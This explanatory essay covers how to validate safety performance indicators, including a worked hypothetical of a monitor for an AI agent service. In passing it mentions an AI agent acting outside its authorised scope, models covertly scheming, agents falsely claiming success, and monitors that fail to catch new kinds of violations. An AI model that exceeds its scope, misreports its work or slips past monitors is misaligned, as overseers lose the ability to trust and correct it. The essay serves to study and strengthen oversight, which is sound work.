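# How to show that a field metric moves when a safety assumption fails

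## What are safety indicators, and what are they supposed to track?

A safety indicator is a measurement that a system's operator keeps taking after release to check whether the system is still as safe as its developers said it would be. Chemical companies have tried to develop such indicators since the middle of the twentieth century, and aviation has its own version. A safety standard for driverless vehicles now requires them, and researchers have begun to propose them for AI systems. Most are counts or rates, such as near misses per month or the number of times a backup had to take over. These numbers mean little without the argument the developers used to justify releasing the system.

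### Safety cases and the assumptions in them

Developers in aerospace, rail and nuclear power write safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a true-or-false statement about some property of the system. Evidence, such as test results or simulation data, supports the claim, and an argument gives the reasoning that connects them. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) presents a safety case as a tree. The root is one broad claim, for example that a driverless shuttle is acceptably safe on its route. Narrower claims about braking or perception branch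 off below it, and evidence supports the lowest ones.

Besides claims and evidence, a safety case rests on assumptions, which are statements that the developers rely on without proving them for all future operation. An assumption often sets a limit on how frequently something happens, such as a battery overheating or a sensor missing a pedestrian. Developers can test such a limit before release, but only under the conditions they thought to test. Philip Koopman, an engineer and an author of the driverless-vehicle standard, raises this problem for the operating environment. A safety case covers one specific application in one specific operating environment, and in *Quick Look At Redefining Safety* (2025), Koopman asks who or what handles the situation when an autonomous system leaves that environment.

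Leveson (2015), in *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*, distinguishes assumptions that were wrong from the start from those that became wrong over time. The assumed rate of battery events for the lithium-ion battery in Boeing's 787 airliner was wrong from the start. Leveson gives that rate as one in 10 million flight hours, but two events occurred in the first 52,000. The Japan Transport Safety Board, using a longer record, counted three in under 250,000 hours. Either count puts the real rate more than a hundred times above the estimate. The Board also found that the fault tree analysis it received, a chart of how component failures combine into an accident, left out the risk of thermal propagation, the spread of heat beyond where it starts.

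Assumptions that were true at release can also become false for more ordinary reasons. Equipment wears in ways the designers did not foresee, operators take shortcuts or switch off safety devices to work faster, and air traffic grows beyond what a system's designers considered. Leveson gives the example of the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, where a release of toxic gas in 1984 became one of the worst industrial accidents in history. Staff had turned off the refrigeration unit that kept the chemical at a safe temperature, most likely to save money. They had also raised the threshold of the high-temperature alarm to match, so the alarm could no longer show that the assumption about refrigeration had failed.

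Safety assumptions can also fail in ways specific to AI systems. Lee and colleagues observe that aircraft software stays frozen after certification, while a company that builds on another firm's language model may find that the model has changed without notice. Developers also retrain and fine-tune models, and give them new tools, after the safety case is written. They often learn what a model can do only after training it.

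A developer may even undermine its own safety assumptions by improving its product. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines an argument by Google DeepMind that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The argument rests on the model lacking sufficient stealth or sufficient situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances. The reviewers note that situational awareness and some of the skills behind stealth also make a product more useful, which gives the developer a reason to strengthen them. They conclude that the safety case needs a sub-argument explaining which observed behaviour would make it invalid. Vehicle safety engineers have a term for a measurement that shows when a safety case is no longer valid.

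### The definition in UL 4600

UL 4600, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), is a standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision. According to the publisher's announcement of the third edition, *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (UL Standards & Engagement, 2023), the safety case distinguishes it from UL's traditional standards. UL 4600 also requires developers to use safety performance indicators (SPIs). As quoted by Ratiu and colleagues, the standard defines an SPI as a metric that is "supported by evidence" and "uses a threshold comparison to condition a claim" in the safety case. Koopman and Kane had proposed this wording in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021). They found the definition in use at the time so general that people were tempted to call almost any measurement an SPI.

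Koopman and Kane explain the sentence term by term. The metric is a value, often a rate such as incidents per million kilometres or maintenance mistakes per thousand repairs. "Supported by evidence" means that the value is measured rather than calculated from theory. To explain the threshold, they use the example of a camera that misses 1% of the objects it should detect. Whether 1% is good enough depends on what the vehicle's other sensors make up for and where the vehicle drives. The threshold accounts for these factors, and comparing the metric with it gives an answer of true or false.

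The last part, conditioning a claim, links the measurement to the safety case. The SPI supports its claim as long as the comparison is true. When the metric crosses its threshold, the comparison becomes false. Koopman and Kane call this an "SPI violation" and treat the claim as falsified, meaning that evidence from the field has shown a gap in what the developers thought they had covered. Not every crossed threshold justifies that conclusion.

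Koopman gives the example of a computer network inside a vehicle that checks each data packet and discards any that arrive corrupted. The designers assume that the network will lose one packet in a million this way. In the field it loses one in ten, which is 100,000 times the assumed rate, yet the vehicle may still be driving normally. The danger is that, with corruption this common, a good many corrupted packets are probably getting past the check. Here the metric is the share of packets lost, the evidence is a count from real vehicles, and the threshold is at or somewhat above one in a million. The claim is that the network delivers data reliably enough for safe driving.

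He gives a similar example with two redundant computers. The designers assume one failure a year, but one of the computers fails every ten minutes. Passengers notice nothing because the other computer takes over each time, but the two will fail together much sooner than the designers calculated.

A single event seldom shows that a safety assumption has failed. Suppose the safety case allows one incident of a certain type per 100 million kilometres, and one vehicle has such an incident. Koopman and Kane note that this may simply be the one incident the safety case allows. To find out, someone has to look for signs that such incidents happen too often across the whole fleet's mileage. A violating event is one occurrence of what the assumption limits, while the assumption itself fails when such events become more frequent than it allows. People who talk about a system "violating its safety case"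 tend to confuse the two.

The definition also excludes many metrics. A metric that has no threshold or isn't tied to a claim is not an SPI, however useful it may be for other purposes. Koopman and Kane's example is how smoothly a vehicle rides in corners. Passengers care about smoothness, so it makes a good key performance indicator, a business measure of how well a product does. A rough ride might correlate with crashes, since sloppy control could cause both, or it might not. Until someone ties smoothness to a claim, a decline in it doesn't point safety engineers to anything they should correct in their argument.

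Collecting more metrics does not make up for failing to tie them to assumptions. Leveson reports that NASA's Space Shuttle programme was collecting 600 metrics a month just before it lost the shuttle Columbia, and that none of them helped to predict the loss. She recommends starting from the assumptions and tracing every indicator back to at least one of them. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), a report from the ExamAI project, likewise proposes SPIs for assumptions as well as for claims. If the safety case assumes that a situation is rare, the operator measures how often it occurs. An unexpected result may reveal a case that nobody considered when writing the argument.

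### Leading and lagging indicators

Engineers also sort indicators by when they move in relation to harm. A lagging indicator counts harm already done, such as collisions or injuries. A leading indicator should move before anyone gets hurt. Koopman and Kane give the example of the number of pedestrians that one sensor channel fails to detect, a failure that the vehicle's other sensors can often compensate for. Ratiu and colleagues give the example of unexpected activations of a fail-safe.

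Ratiu and colleagues report that UL 4600 does not accept lagging indicators alone, since a collision count, for example, rises only after collisions. Leading indicators usually belong to claims lower in the tree, which fail more often and with milder consequences because safety mechanisms and margins keep a local fault from becoming an accident. Laxman, Jiby and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *From Uncertainty Representation to Safety Performance Monitoring for Operational Safety Assurance* that SPIs on sufficiently detailed sub-claims can warn of a problem before a safety-critical event.

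"Leading" describes an indicator's timing relative to harm. An indicator can move well before the first injury but months after the assumption failed. Leveson instead defines a leading indicator as a warning sign that a safety-related assumption is broken or dangerously weak. A near-miss count may or may not meet that definition.

### What ties the metric to the assumption?

Under UL 4600's definition, a metric crossing its threshold counts against the claim, but the definition gives no reason to think the metric would cross the threshold if the claim were false. An engineer could pick a real claim, take real measurements and set a sensible-looking threshold, and the metric could still stay flat while the assumption fails. Ratiu and colleagues acknowledge that an SPI catches only some of the ways a claim can be false, so the claim can fail while the SPI remains true. They build an argument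 structure partly in response.

In the network example, the indicator is closely connected to the assumption, because the designers made an assumption about lost packets and the operator counts lost packets. The connection is often much less direct. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators* (Schubert, Loba and colleagues, 2026) works through the example of a vehicle approaching a crosswalk. The safety engineers want to monitor the probability that the vehicle fails to detect a pedestrian, but no one can measure that directly while driving, so the specialists propose substitutes. Some are estimates of how uncertain the perception software is about its own output. Others are conditions known to affect perception, such as weather, time of day and vehicle speed. Each may be a reasonable choice, but a rise in estimated uncertainty shows that the vehicle is missing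 more pedestrians only if the two are correlated on the roads where it drives, and somebody has to establish that they are.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which deals with AI systems that act in the physical world, asks developers to specify five things for each monitored condition: the assumption, the signal, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and who has authority to confirm or resolve the event. It also lists ways a monitor can fail, including incomplete coverage, stale information, wrong thresholds and too many alerts. A developer can specify all five things and still have no evidence that the signal tracks the assumption.

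### An AI agent service with a monitor

A hypothetical company runs an AI agent, a program that takes actions for customers, which handles 2 million tasks a week. In its safety case, the company assumes that the agent acts outside its authorised scope in at most 1 task in 100,000. At that limit, there would be 20 violations a week.

An automated monitor reads a random 25% of the task logs. It catches 60% of the violating events it reads and mistakenly flags 1 in 10,000 harmless tasks. People then check every flag, and for simplicity we assume they always judge correctly. The metric is the number of flags they confirm.

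| Average per week, with the agent exactly at the assumed limit | |
|---|---|
| Tasks | 2,000,000 |
| Violating events | 20 |
| Logs that the monitor reads | 500,000 |
| Violating events in those logs | 5 |
| Violating events that the monitor flags | 3 |
| Harmless tasks that the monitor flags | about 50 |
| Flags for people to check | about 53 |
| Confirmed alerts | 3 |

The company detects 3 of its 20 violating events, or 15%, and people work through some 50 false flags to find them. Three is an average, and chance alone will produce weeks with one confirmed alert and weeks with five or six, so the company cannot simply use three as the threshold. Without a threshold, the company has a metric and an assumption but not yet an SPI as UL 4600 defines it.

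The metric rises when the assumption fails, as long as the monitor keeps reading 25% of the logs and catching 60% of the violating events it reads. If the agent starts to exceed its scope in 1 task in 50,000, violating events double to 40 a week and confirmed alerts rise to an average of 6. But suppose an update to the underlying model triples violating events to 60 a week, and most of the new ones take a form the monitor rarely recognises, so its catch rate drops to 20%. The monitor reads 15 of them and flags 3, so the company's weekly report still shows three confirmed alerts, the same as when the assumption held. The metric can also rise when the agent hasn't changed. If the company decides to read half the logs, confirmed alerts double to 6.

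## When does a metric really track an assumption?

A model update in the agent service tripled the violating events, but the company still counted three confirmed alerts a week, so its metric no longer measured what the safety case needed. Psychologists have long argued about a similar problem, because they use test scores to measure things they can't observe directly, such as anxiety or intelligence. They call a test valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure, but disagree about what that requires.

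### Two accounts of validity

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) defines validity causally. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the results. A correlation is not enough. Tall people tend to weigh more, but a bathroom scale does not measure height. The paper therefore argues that researchers should study the processes by which the attribute affects the score.

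This definition first requires the attribute to exist, so "acting outside the authorised scope" has to refer to definite events. If the company has written the agent's scope so loosely that two reviewers would classify the same task differently, there is no definite rate for the metric to follow. The definition also requires that a rise in the rate of such events itself increases the number of confirmed alerts, and the company should be able to explain how.

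The causal definition is also conditional. If the attribute varies, the reading varies with it. A ruler is still valid when it is used only on rods of equal length, even though its readings then correlate with nothing. Field data often have the same lack of variation. After a year in which the assumption held and violating events stayed near their usual rate, the company has little evidence about what the metric would do if the assumption failed.

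*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) offers an older account for cases where researchers have no accepted true value to compare a test with. It starts from a "nomological network", a system of laws that connects the attribute being tested to other attributes and to things researchers can observe. Researchers gain confidence in the test as the network's predictions come true.

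Their example is a test meant to measure proneness to anxiety. Its scores correlate with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam. This could mean that the test measures anxiety or that it measures academic ambition. But the scores also correlate with other students' ratings of how tense a person is, and they hardly correlate with social class or career aims, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation.

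The agent company could write down a small network of this type before looking at any data. If the workload doubles, confirmed alerts should double, while alerts per task should stay the same. Customer complaints about unwanted actions should rise in roughly the same weeks as the alerts. The number of confirmed alerts should not depend on which reviewers are on duty, because it would then partly measure differences between reviewers.

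Cronbach and Meehl consider it more powerful to change the attribute deliberately and retest than to wait for uncontrolled changes. They also recommend watching how people arrive at their answers. If students fail a mathematics test because they misread the questions, a low score doesn't show that they are weak at mathematics. For a monitor, the equivalent is reading the flagged logs to see what triggered each flag.

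Schimmack writes in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's recommendation to quantify validity with nomological networks, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are. *Repositioning Construct Validity Theory* proposes replacing these networks with pragmatic theories, judged by how well they explain. A loose network also fits too many things. For example, a count that rises with workload and with complaints might equally track out-of-scope actions or ordinary software bugs.

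Safety engineers can use the two accounts together. The causal definition specifies what must be true of the metric, and a list of predictions provides ways to check whether it is.

Some useful metrics don't meet the causal definition. Cronbach and Meehl describe an employer who gives applicants a test with blocks. The employer doesn't care how well anyone handles blocks, but the score may predict something that matters on the job. The specialists in the crosswalk example proposed a similar predictor, weather, as a substitute for the probability of missing a pedestrian. Fog can make a vehicle miss pedestrians, so an operator can use it as a warning even though missed pedestrians don't cause fog. But a metric that tracks one cause of failure gives no warning of failures that have other causes. If a software update makes the cameras worse in clear weather, the vehicle will miss more pedestrians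 and the weather metric won't move.

### From the assumption to the count

The causal account asks for the steps between the attribute and the reading, and for most field metrics engineers can list them. When the assumption fails, violating events become more frequent. Each event leaves a trace, such as an entry in a log. A person or a program finds the trace and records it, and someone counts the records. In the agent service, the average number of confirmed alerts per week is a product of six numbers:

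*C* = *N* × *p* × *t* × *s* × *r* × *h*

Here *N* is the number of tasks, and *p* is the share of tasks in which the agent exceeds its scope. A share *t* of these violations leaves a trace in the logs. The monitor reads a share *s* of the logs and catches a share *r* of the violations in them. Reviewers confirm a share *h* of the correct flags. If every violation leaves a trace and reviewers confirm every correct flag, the formula gives 2,000,000 × 0.00001 × 1 × 0.25 × 0.6 × 1 = 3 confirmed violations.

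The assumption concerns only *p*. The count follows *p* as long as the other five numbers stay the same. If *p* doubles, confirmed alerts should double too, but any one of these changes would keep them at 3:

| What else changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks per week | 2,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Violating events that leave a trace in the logs | 100% | 50% |
| Logs that the monitor reads | 25% | 12.5% |
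| Violating events caught in the logs that the monitor reads | 60% | 30% |
| Correct flags that people confirm | 100% | 50% |

The company knows how many tasks it handles and how many logs the monitor reads, so it can correct for both by dividing. It cannot see the other three numbers, so it needs separate evidence for each. If the agent starts using a tool that writes no logs, the data won't show that traces are missing. If the monitor's catch rate falls, the result looks the same as good behaviour by the agent.

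Changes in the hidden numbers often depend on the agent's behaviour. In the example, the model update both raised the number of violations and lowered the monitor's catch rate. A new tool can also create opportunities for violations and leave fewer traces of them. In both cases, the change that makes the assumption fail also weakens the metric, so the count is least reliable when the company needs it.

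The chain can also break before the first event. The company counts every out-of-scope action equally, whether the agent read a file it shouldn't have or deleted it. If the agent exceeds its scope as rarely as before but does far more damage each time, the service becomes more dangerous even though the assumption still holds as written and the count is correct. A better monitor would not help, because the fault lies in the assumption.

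### Injury rates at Texas City

A metric can have a sound chain and still be attached to the wrong assumption. An explosion and fire at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured 180 on 23 March 2005, according to the US Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). Before the explosions, a drum quickly overfilled with liquid, which shot out of the stack (Chemical Safety Board, 2025).

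Hopkins (2009), in *Thinking about process safety indicators*, reports that before the accident the refinery's recordable injury rate was a third of the industry average. In 2004 the rate had improved so much that BP made an extra payment to the whole workforce.

An independent panel led by James Baker reviewed safety at BP's American refineries. It concluded that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for a sign of acceptable process safety (quoted by Izundu in the *Oil & Gas Journal*). Process safety means preventing escapes of toxic or flammable substances, and the fires and explosions that can follow. The US Department of Energy (2007) wrote in a summary of the panel's findings that relying on the injury rate had created a false sense of confidence.

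Hopkins explains that the injury rate was the wrong number because most workplace injuries come from falls, trips, vehicle accidents and similar hazards that have little to do with what a plant processes. The rate therefore shows how well a company manages those hazards. Process safety can get much worse with hardly any more injuries, until a disaster causes many at once. He points to the Esso gas plant at Longford in Australia, which had an impeccable rate of lost-time injuries while it was managing its major hazards poorly.

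Cronbach and Meehl point out that, strictly speaking, researchers validate a principle for making inferences, and one test can support some inferences and not others. An injury rate supports conclusions about trips and falls, but BP used it to draw a conclusion about explosions.

The refinery also had a metric that was much closer to the hazard. Hopkins reports that the site counted losses of containment, such as spills, and that these rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004, an increase of 52%. One would expect such a rise if process safety was getting worse. But little at the site depended on the count. Half of the bonus for most workers depended on cutting costs and a tenth on safety, which BP measured by injuries. Managers' contracts contained no process safety metrics either.

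The injury rate did not even capture all harm to workers. Three people died at the site in 2004, two of them in process-related incidents, but the rate still improved because its official definition excludes deaths. The metric failed at the last step, when recorded events were counted.

The panel partly blamed BP's reliance on lagging indicators. Hopkins disagrees, and he has the better argument. The panel itself recommended that BP adopt a single count of fires, explosions, losses of containment and process-related injuries, which is also a lagging indicator. The problem with the injury rate was that it measured the wrong hazard. BP would have learned no more about the risk of an explosion from a leading indicator of trips and falls.

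Regulators made a similar choice. Don Holmstrom, who supervised the Chemical Safety Board's investigation, said the US workplace safety agency concentrated its inspections on sites with high injury rates, which he thought had drawn attention away from rare but catastrophic process accidents (Oil & Gas Journal, *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*). The agency carried out only one planned process safety inspection at Texas City, in 1998, although the refinery had fatal accidents between 1985 and 2005.

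A count that is closer to the hazard still needs careful definition. For its recommended indicator, the panel's definition of a fire included soot inside a distillation tower and a short circuit in a 120-volt switch, but excluded a fire in an office rubbish bin. Without such rules, two sites with the same number of fires could report quite different counts.

### Faults that a backup hides

Redundancy can keep a metric from moving when an assumption fails, even if the metric measures the right hazard. Koopman's example of two redundant computers, each assumed to fail once a year, shows how large a change can stay hidden. If we also assume that the vehicle runs all the time, that a failed computer takes one minute to restart, and that the two fail independently, both would be down together about once in 260,000 years.

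Now one of the computers starts to fail every ten minutes, or about 52,560 times a year. The other still fails once a year, so the vehicle can expect to lose both about once in five years, more than 50,000 times as often as before. An operator who counts the journeys on which the vehicle loses both computers would probably still count zero for years after the assumption failed.

The operator can fix this by logging every failure of either computer, including those the other one covers. Similarly, if a vehicle has three kinds of sensor and acts on what the majority detects, the operator can log each occasion when one sensor disagrees with the other two. This count tracks faults in single sensors but does not track faults that all three share. If all three miss the same pedestrian, they agree with one another and the log records nothing.

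For each safety control, a company can measure how often the control fails when the plant needs it, how often it fails during tests, or how much testing the company does. Hopkins prefers failures in use, because each one brings the plant a step closer to a major incident. When they are too rare to give a meaningful rate, he says the company should count test failures instead, and turn to the amount of testing only if test failures are also too rare.

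Measures of activity are the furthest removed from the assumption. A company can test every alarm on schedule and find that many don't work, or fall behind schedule while all its alarms work. Hopkins gives the example of Chinese coal mines, where thousands of miners were dying every year. If the industry carried out more safety audits and just as many miners died, nobody would conclude that safety had improved.

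### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have studied stand-in measurements in depth. To learn whether a drug prevents deaths, they may have to follow thousands of patients for years. Measuring something that is supposed to track the risk of death, such as blood pressure, is quicker. They call the stand-in a surrogate endpoint and the outcome they care about the true endpoint. A field metric relates to a safety assumption in a similar way.

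The biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict definition in 1989. A surrogate is acceptable if a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate is also a valid test of whether it affects the true endpoint. Statisticians usually break this down into four criteria. The treatment has to affect the surrogate, and it has to affect the true endpoint. The surrogate has to be associated with the true endpoint. Finally, the surrogate must capture the treatment's whole effect, which in symbols is

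P(*T* | *S*, *Z*) = P(*T* | *S*)

where *T* is the true endpoint, *S* the surrogate and *Z* the treatment. Once a doctor knows the patient's surrogate reading, learning which treatment the patient received should not change the estimated chance of death.

The last criterion is by far the hardest to meet, as the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial showed. After a heart attack, patients who have frequent extra beats that start in the heart's lower chambers are more likely to die suddenly. Drugs such as encainide and flecainide suppress these beats, so doctors expected them to save lives.

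The investigators gave the drugs to heart attack survivors and kept in the main trial only those whose extra beats the drugs suppressed. They then randomly assigned them to continue on a drug or take a placebo. Echt and colleagues reported in 1991 that, after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo. Arrhythmia caused 43 of the deaths in the drug group and 16 in the placebo group.

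Anyone who had judged the drugs by the extra beats alone would have recommended them. Extra beats really were associated with death, but suppressing them did not remove the danger. A damaged heart probably produces both the extra beats and the sudden deaths, and the drugs probably had dangerous effects of their own. The causal account leads one to expect this kind of failure when a surrogate and the true endpoint move together because of a common cause, and a treatment changes the surrogate without removing that cause.

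Prentice's last criterion applies to the agent service. The surrogate is the number of confirmed alerts, the true endpoint is the rate of violating events, and the treatment is the model update. Before the update, three alerts a week corresponded to about 20 violating events. After it, three alerts a week corresponded to 60. Even when the alert count is known, the estimate of violating events depends on whether the update has happened, so the metric does not capture the update's whole effect.

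The trial also shows that a correlation seen in ordinary operation may not hold after an intervention. Extra beats had predicted deaths among patients who were not taking the drugs, but this did not show that they would do so among patients who were. If a company finds that alerts and violating events moved together over a year without major changes to the agent, that is good evidence about similar periods. It is weaker evidence about the week after an update, and weaker still if the company has trained the agent to avoid the monitor's flags.

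Field metrics are usually harder to check than this surrogate was. The investigators discovered that the surrogate had misled them because they could count the deaths in both groups. A company that monitors its product rarely has such a count. To check its metric, it needs a better but more expensive method, such as having people read a random sample of logs in full, and it needs to repeat the check when the system changes.

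### What a crossed threshold proves

Under Koopman and Kane's rule, a claim is false if its SPI crosses the threshold, but the claim can also be false without the SPI crossing it. An SPI that stays within its threshold is therefore weak evidence for the claim unless we also know that the metric would have moved if the claim had been false.

A large safety case also has more claims than a developer can feasibly attach SPIs to. To find the gaps, Ratiu and colleagues propose extra monitors called meta-SPIs. One goes off when a loss occurs but no SPI in the lower parts of the safety case has been violated. Another goes off when an SPI on a high-level claim is violated but none below it are.

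These monitors, the meta-SPIs, would be easy to add, but they trigger only after an SPI or a loss has revealed the failure. They would then show that the lower-level indicators had missed something, which is useful for the next failure. Ratiu and colleagues propose the monitors but leave validation to future work.

The rule that a crossed threshold makes the claim false is too strong for many claims. It works for a claim that something never happens. For example, one confirmed unapproved transfer disproves the claim that an agent never transfers money without approval. Most safety assumptions limit a rate instead, and Koopman and Kane themselves accept that a single incident may fall within the limit.

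Chance can push a rate metric over its threshold even when the assumption holds. Suppose the agent company sets its threshold at six confirmed alerts in a week. If violating events occur independently and the agent is exactly at its assumed limit, there will be six or more alerts in about 8% of weeks, so the company would wrongly declare its safety case falsified about four times a year.

A change elsewhere in the chain can also push the metric over its threshold. For instance, the company might start reading more of the logs and forget to adjust the threshold. Cronbach and Meehl describe the same difficulty in psychology. When a prediction fails, the test may not measure the attribute, the theory behind the prediction may be wrong, or the researchers may have designed the study badly.

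A crossed threshold is therefore stronger evidence when the excess is larger and the metric measures the assumption more directly. In Koopman's network example, the operator counted lost packets directly, and the loss rate was 100,000 times the assumed rate, which chance cannot explain. Six alerts where the company expected three is much weaker evidence, because the excess is far smaller and the count depends on a monitor and a team of reviewers.

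The strict rule still has the practical advantage of making the developer explain why the claim survives, whereas a looser rule would let people dismiss each alarm as bad luck. Ratiu and colleagues require a root-cause analysis for every SPI violation, in which a developer can distinguish a failed assumption from chance or a change in the monitoring. They would also trigger a monitor when the analysis finds no conclusive cause, because the operator then needs better diagnostics. A reasonable compromise is to treat the claim as suspended when the metric crosses the threshold, and as false once the analysis has ruled out the other explanations.

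### Three conditions for a field metric

A metric tracks an assumption well enough to protect people if it moves when the assumption fails, stays steady when the assumption holds, and moves in time to prevent harm.

Whether a metric responds depends on how the assumption fails, because a monitor detects some violations far better than others. A company that promises its metric will respond should therefore say which failures it means and how large they must be for the metric to respond. For each failure, it should be able to explain step by step how the failure changes the count, and give evidence for every step it cannot observe directly.

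A metric stays quiet if it does not rise when the assumption still holds and only something else has changed, such as the workload, the share of logs the monitor reads or the reviewers on duty. The company can correct for some of these changes by dividing the count by the number of logs read. Any metric based on counts will still sometimes rise by chance, so the company also has to decide how many false alarms a year it will accept, given that each one requires a root-cause analysis.

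How quickly the metric must respond depends on what happens while the company waits. Ratiu and colleagues ask for leading indicators that move early enough for the operator to react before a loss, and note that the time available depends on fleet size and how much the risk has grown. They also propose a monitor that goes off when an SPI is violated again before anyone has finished analysing the previous violation, a sign that the operator can no longer keep up.

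After the update that tripled the agent's violations, each week of delay results in 40 more violating events than the safety case allows. If each is a minor nuisance, the company may be able to tolerate a few weeks of delay. But if one out-of-scope action could delete a customer's database, a weekly count is too slow, however closely it follows the violation rate, and the company needs a control that blocks such actions.

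## How often does a metric miss real events or flag harmless ones?

Engineers can describe a monitor's errors with a two-by-two table, which sorts cases by what happened and by what the monitor did. This is the table for the agent company's monitor in an average week, with the agent exactly at its assumed limit:

| Logs the monitor reads in a week | Violating event | Harmless task | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
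| Flagged | 3 | 50 | 53 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 499,945 | 499,947 |
| Total | 5 | 499,995 | 500,000 |

Sensitivity, which AI researchers usually call recall, is the share of violating events that the monitor flags. Here it is 3 of 5, or 60%. Specificity is the share of harmless tasks that the monitor leaves unflagged, which is 99.99%. Reviewers who open a flagged log need to know the chance that the flag marks a real violation. This chance is called the positive predictive value, or precision, and here it is 3 of 53, or about 6%.

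Overall accuracy is not a useful measure when events are this rare, because a monitor that never flagged anything would classify 99.999% of these logs correctly, slightly more than the company's monitor does.

### Why most flags are false

Predictive value can change a great deal even when sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The number of false flags barely changes, because the number of harmless tasks is always close to 500,000, but the number of real flags rises as violations become more common.

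| Tasks that violate the scope | Real flags per week | False flags per week | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30 | 50 | 38% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3 | 50 | 6% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.3 | 50 | 0.6% |

If the agent becomes ten times safer, reviewers still read 50 false flags a week but find a real violation only about every three weeks, so they may well start to skim. The company would gain more by reducing false flags than by catching more violations. At the assumed limit, catching every violation would raise the predictive value to 9%, while halving the false flags would raise it to 11%.

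*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the social media company Pinterest uses a large language model (LLM) to label a daily sample of content and estimate how much of what users see breaks its rules. If 0.1% of views go to violating content and the model wrongly labels 0.1% of harmless content as violating, about half of its detections are false. Missed violations distort the estimate less, because missing a tenth of them lowers the measured rate by a tenth, however rare violations are. Pinterest therefore writes its prompts to minimise false positives while keeping recall above a set level.

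Tests of monitors often include many violations, which hides the effect of rarity. *SafetyDrift* (2026) compares monitors for AI agents on 72 recorded runs, 38 with a violation and 34 without. An LLM judge that saw no earlier steps detected 52.6% of the violating runs and flagged 38.2% of the safe ones, so about 60% of its flags were correct. With the same error rates in the agent service, it would flag about 191,000 harmless tasks a week, and about 1 flag in 73,000 would be correct.

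An operator can also trade one error for the other by choosing how much to flag. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports on a detector for runs in which an AI agent claimed success but had failed. When the detector flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, it caught 72% of these false successes, and half of its flags were false. When it flagged 5%, it caught 51%. The best LLM judge caught 13% at the 10% level and 6% at the 5% level. These figures imply that about 7% of all runs were false successes, so the detector had far more to find than a monitor in the agent service would.

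### Detecting an event and detecting a failure

In field monitoring, sensitivity can refer to single events or to failures of the assumption, which are what the company ultimately wants to detect. The company's sensitivity to single events across all tasks is only 15%, because the monitor reads a quarter of the logs. Its sensitivity to failures of the assumption is the chance that its metric raises an alarm once violations have become too frequent.

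A metric can be much more likely to detect a failed assumption than its monitor is to catch a single violating event. Suppose the monitor catches 15% of violating events and the company sets its threshold at six confirmed alerts in a week. If violating events triple from 20 to 60 a week while the monitor works as before, confirmed alerts rise from an average of 3 to an average of 9, and the company sees six or more in about 88% of weeks. Specificity also differs between single tasks and whole weeks. The monitor flags only 0.01% of harmless tasks, but the company gets a false alarm in about 8% of the weeks when the assumption holds.

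Public health officials similarly distinguish between finding patients and noticing an outbreak. CDC, the US public health agency, added a framework for outbreak detection to its general guidelines on evaluating surveillance. The framework covers a system's promptness, sensitivity and predictive values in detecting outbreaks. CDC also warned that investigating false alarms can cost a great deal.

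For detecting a rise in violations, a stable catch rate is more valuable than a high one, because a monitor can detect most events and still miss the failure of an assumption. For example, a second monitor might catch 90% of familiar violations and none of a new kind. At the assumed limit it flags 4.5 violations a week, against 3 for the company's monitor, so it looks better. If an update to the agent then adds 40 violations a week of the new kind, the second monitor still flags 4.5, while a monitor that catches 60% of every kind flags 27.

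The company also needs to know the catch rate, because the assumption sets an absolute limit of 1 in 100,000. If the rate is stable but unknown, a tripling of violations still triples the confirmed alerts, so the company can detect the change but can't tell whether violations exceed the limit. If the monitor catches 30% of the violations it reads, three confirmed alerts a week correspond to 40 violating events. The assumption was then false from the first week, and the company won't see a rise in alerts.

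False flags also make a failure harder to detect. If the company counted all flags instead of only those its reviewers confirm, a tripling of violations would raise the weekly count from about 53 to about 59. A count of that size typically varies by about 7 by chance, so the company would probably not notice the increase.

With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, Pinterest's team can typically detect a weekly shift of 5 to 6.5% in a policy area's average, although its model mislabels some content. Dobi and colleagues warn that false positives raise the measured rate when violations are rare. When an alert goes off, the team therefore relabels the same sample and sends the items that influence the estimate most to human experts before it accepts the rise as real.

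### Correcting a flag rate for known errors

If a company knows its monitor's error rates, it can estimate the true rate of violations from the share of tasks the monitor flags. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) gives the correction for medicine and shows that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of how common a disease is.

Let *f* be the share of logs that the monitor flags, *p* the true share of violating tasks, *Se* the sensitivity and *Sp* the specificity. Some flags come from violations that the monitor catches and the rest from harmless tasks that it flags by mistake:

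*f* = *Se* × *p* + (1 − *Sp*) × (1 − *p*)

Solving for *p* gives the Rogan-Gladen formula:

*p* = (*f* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)

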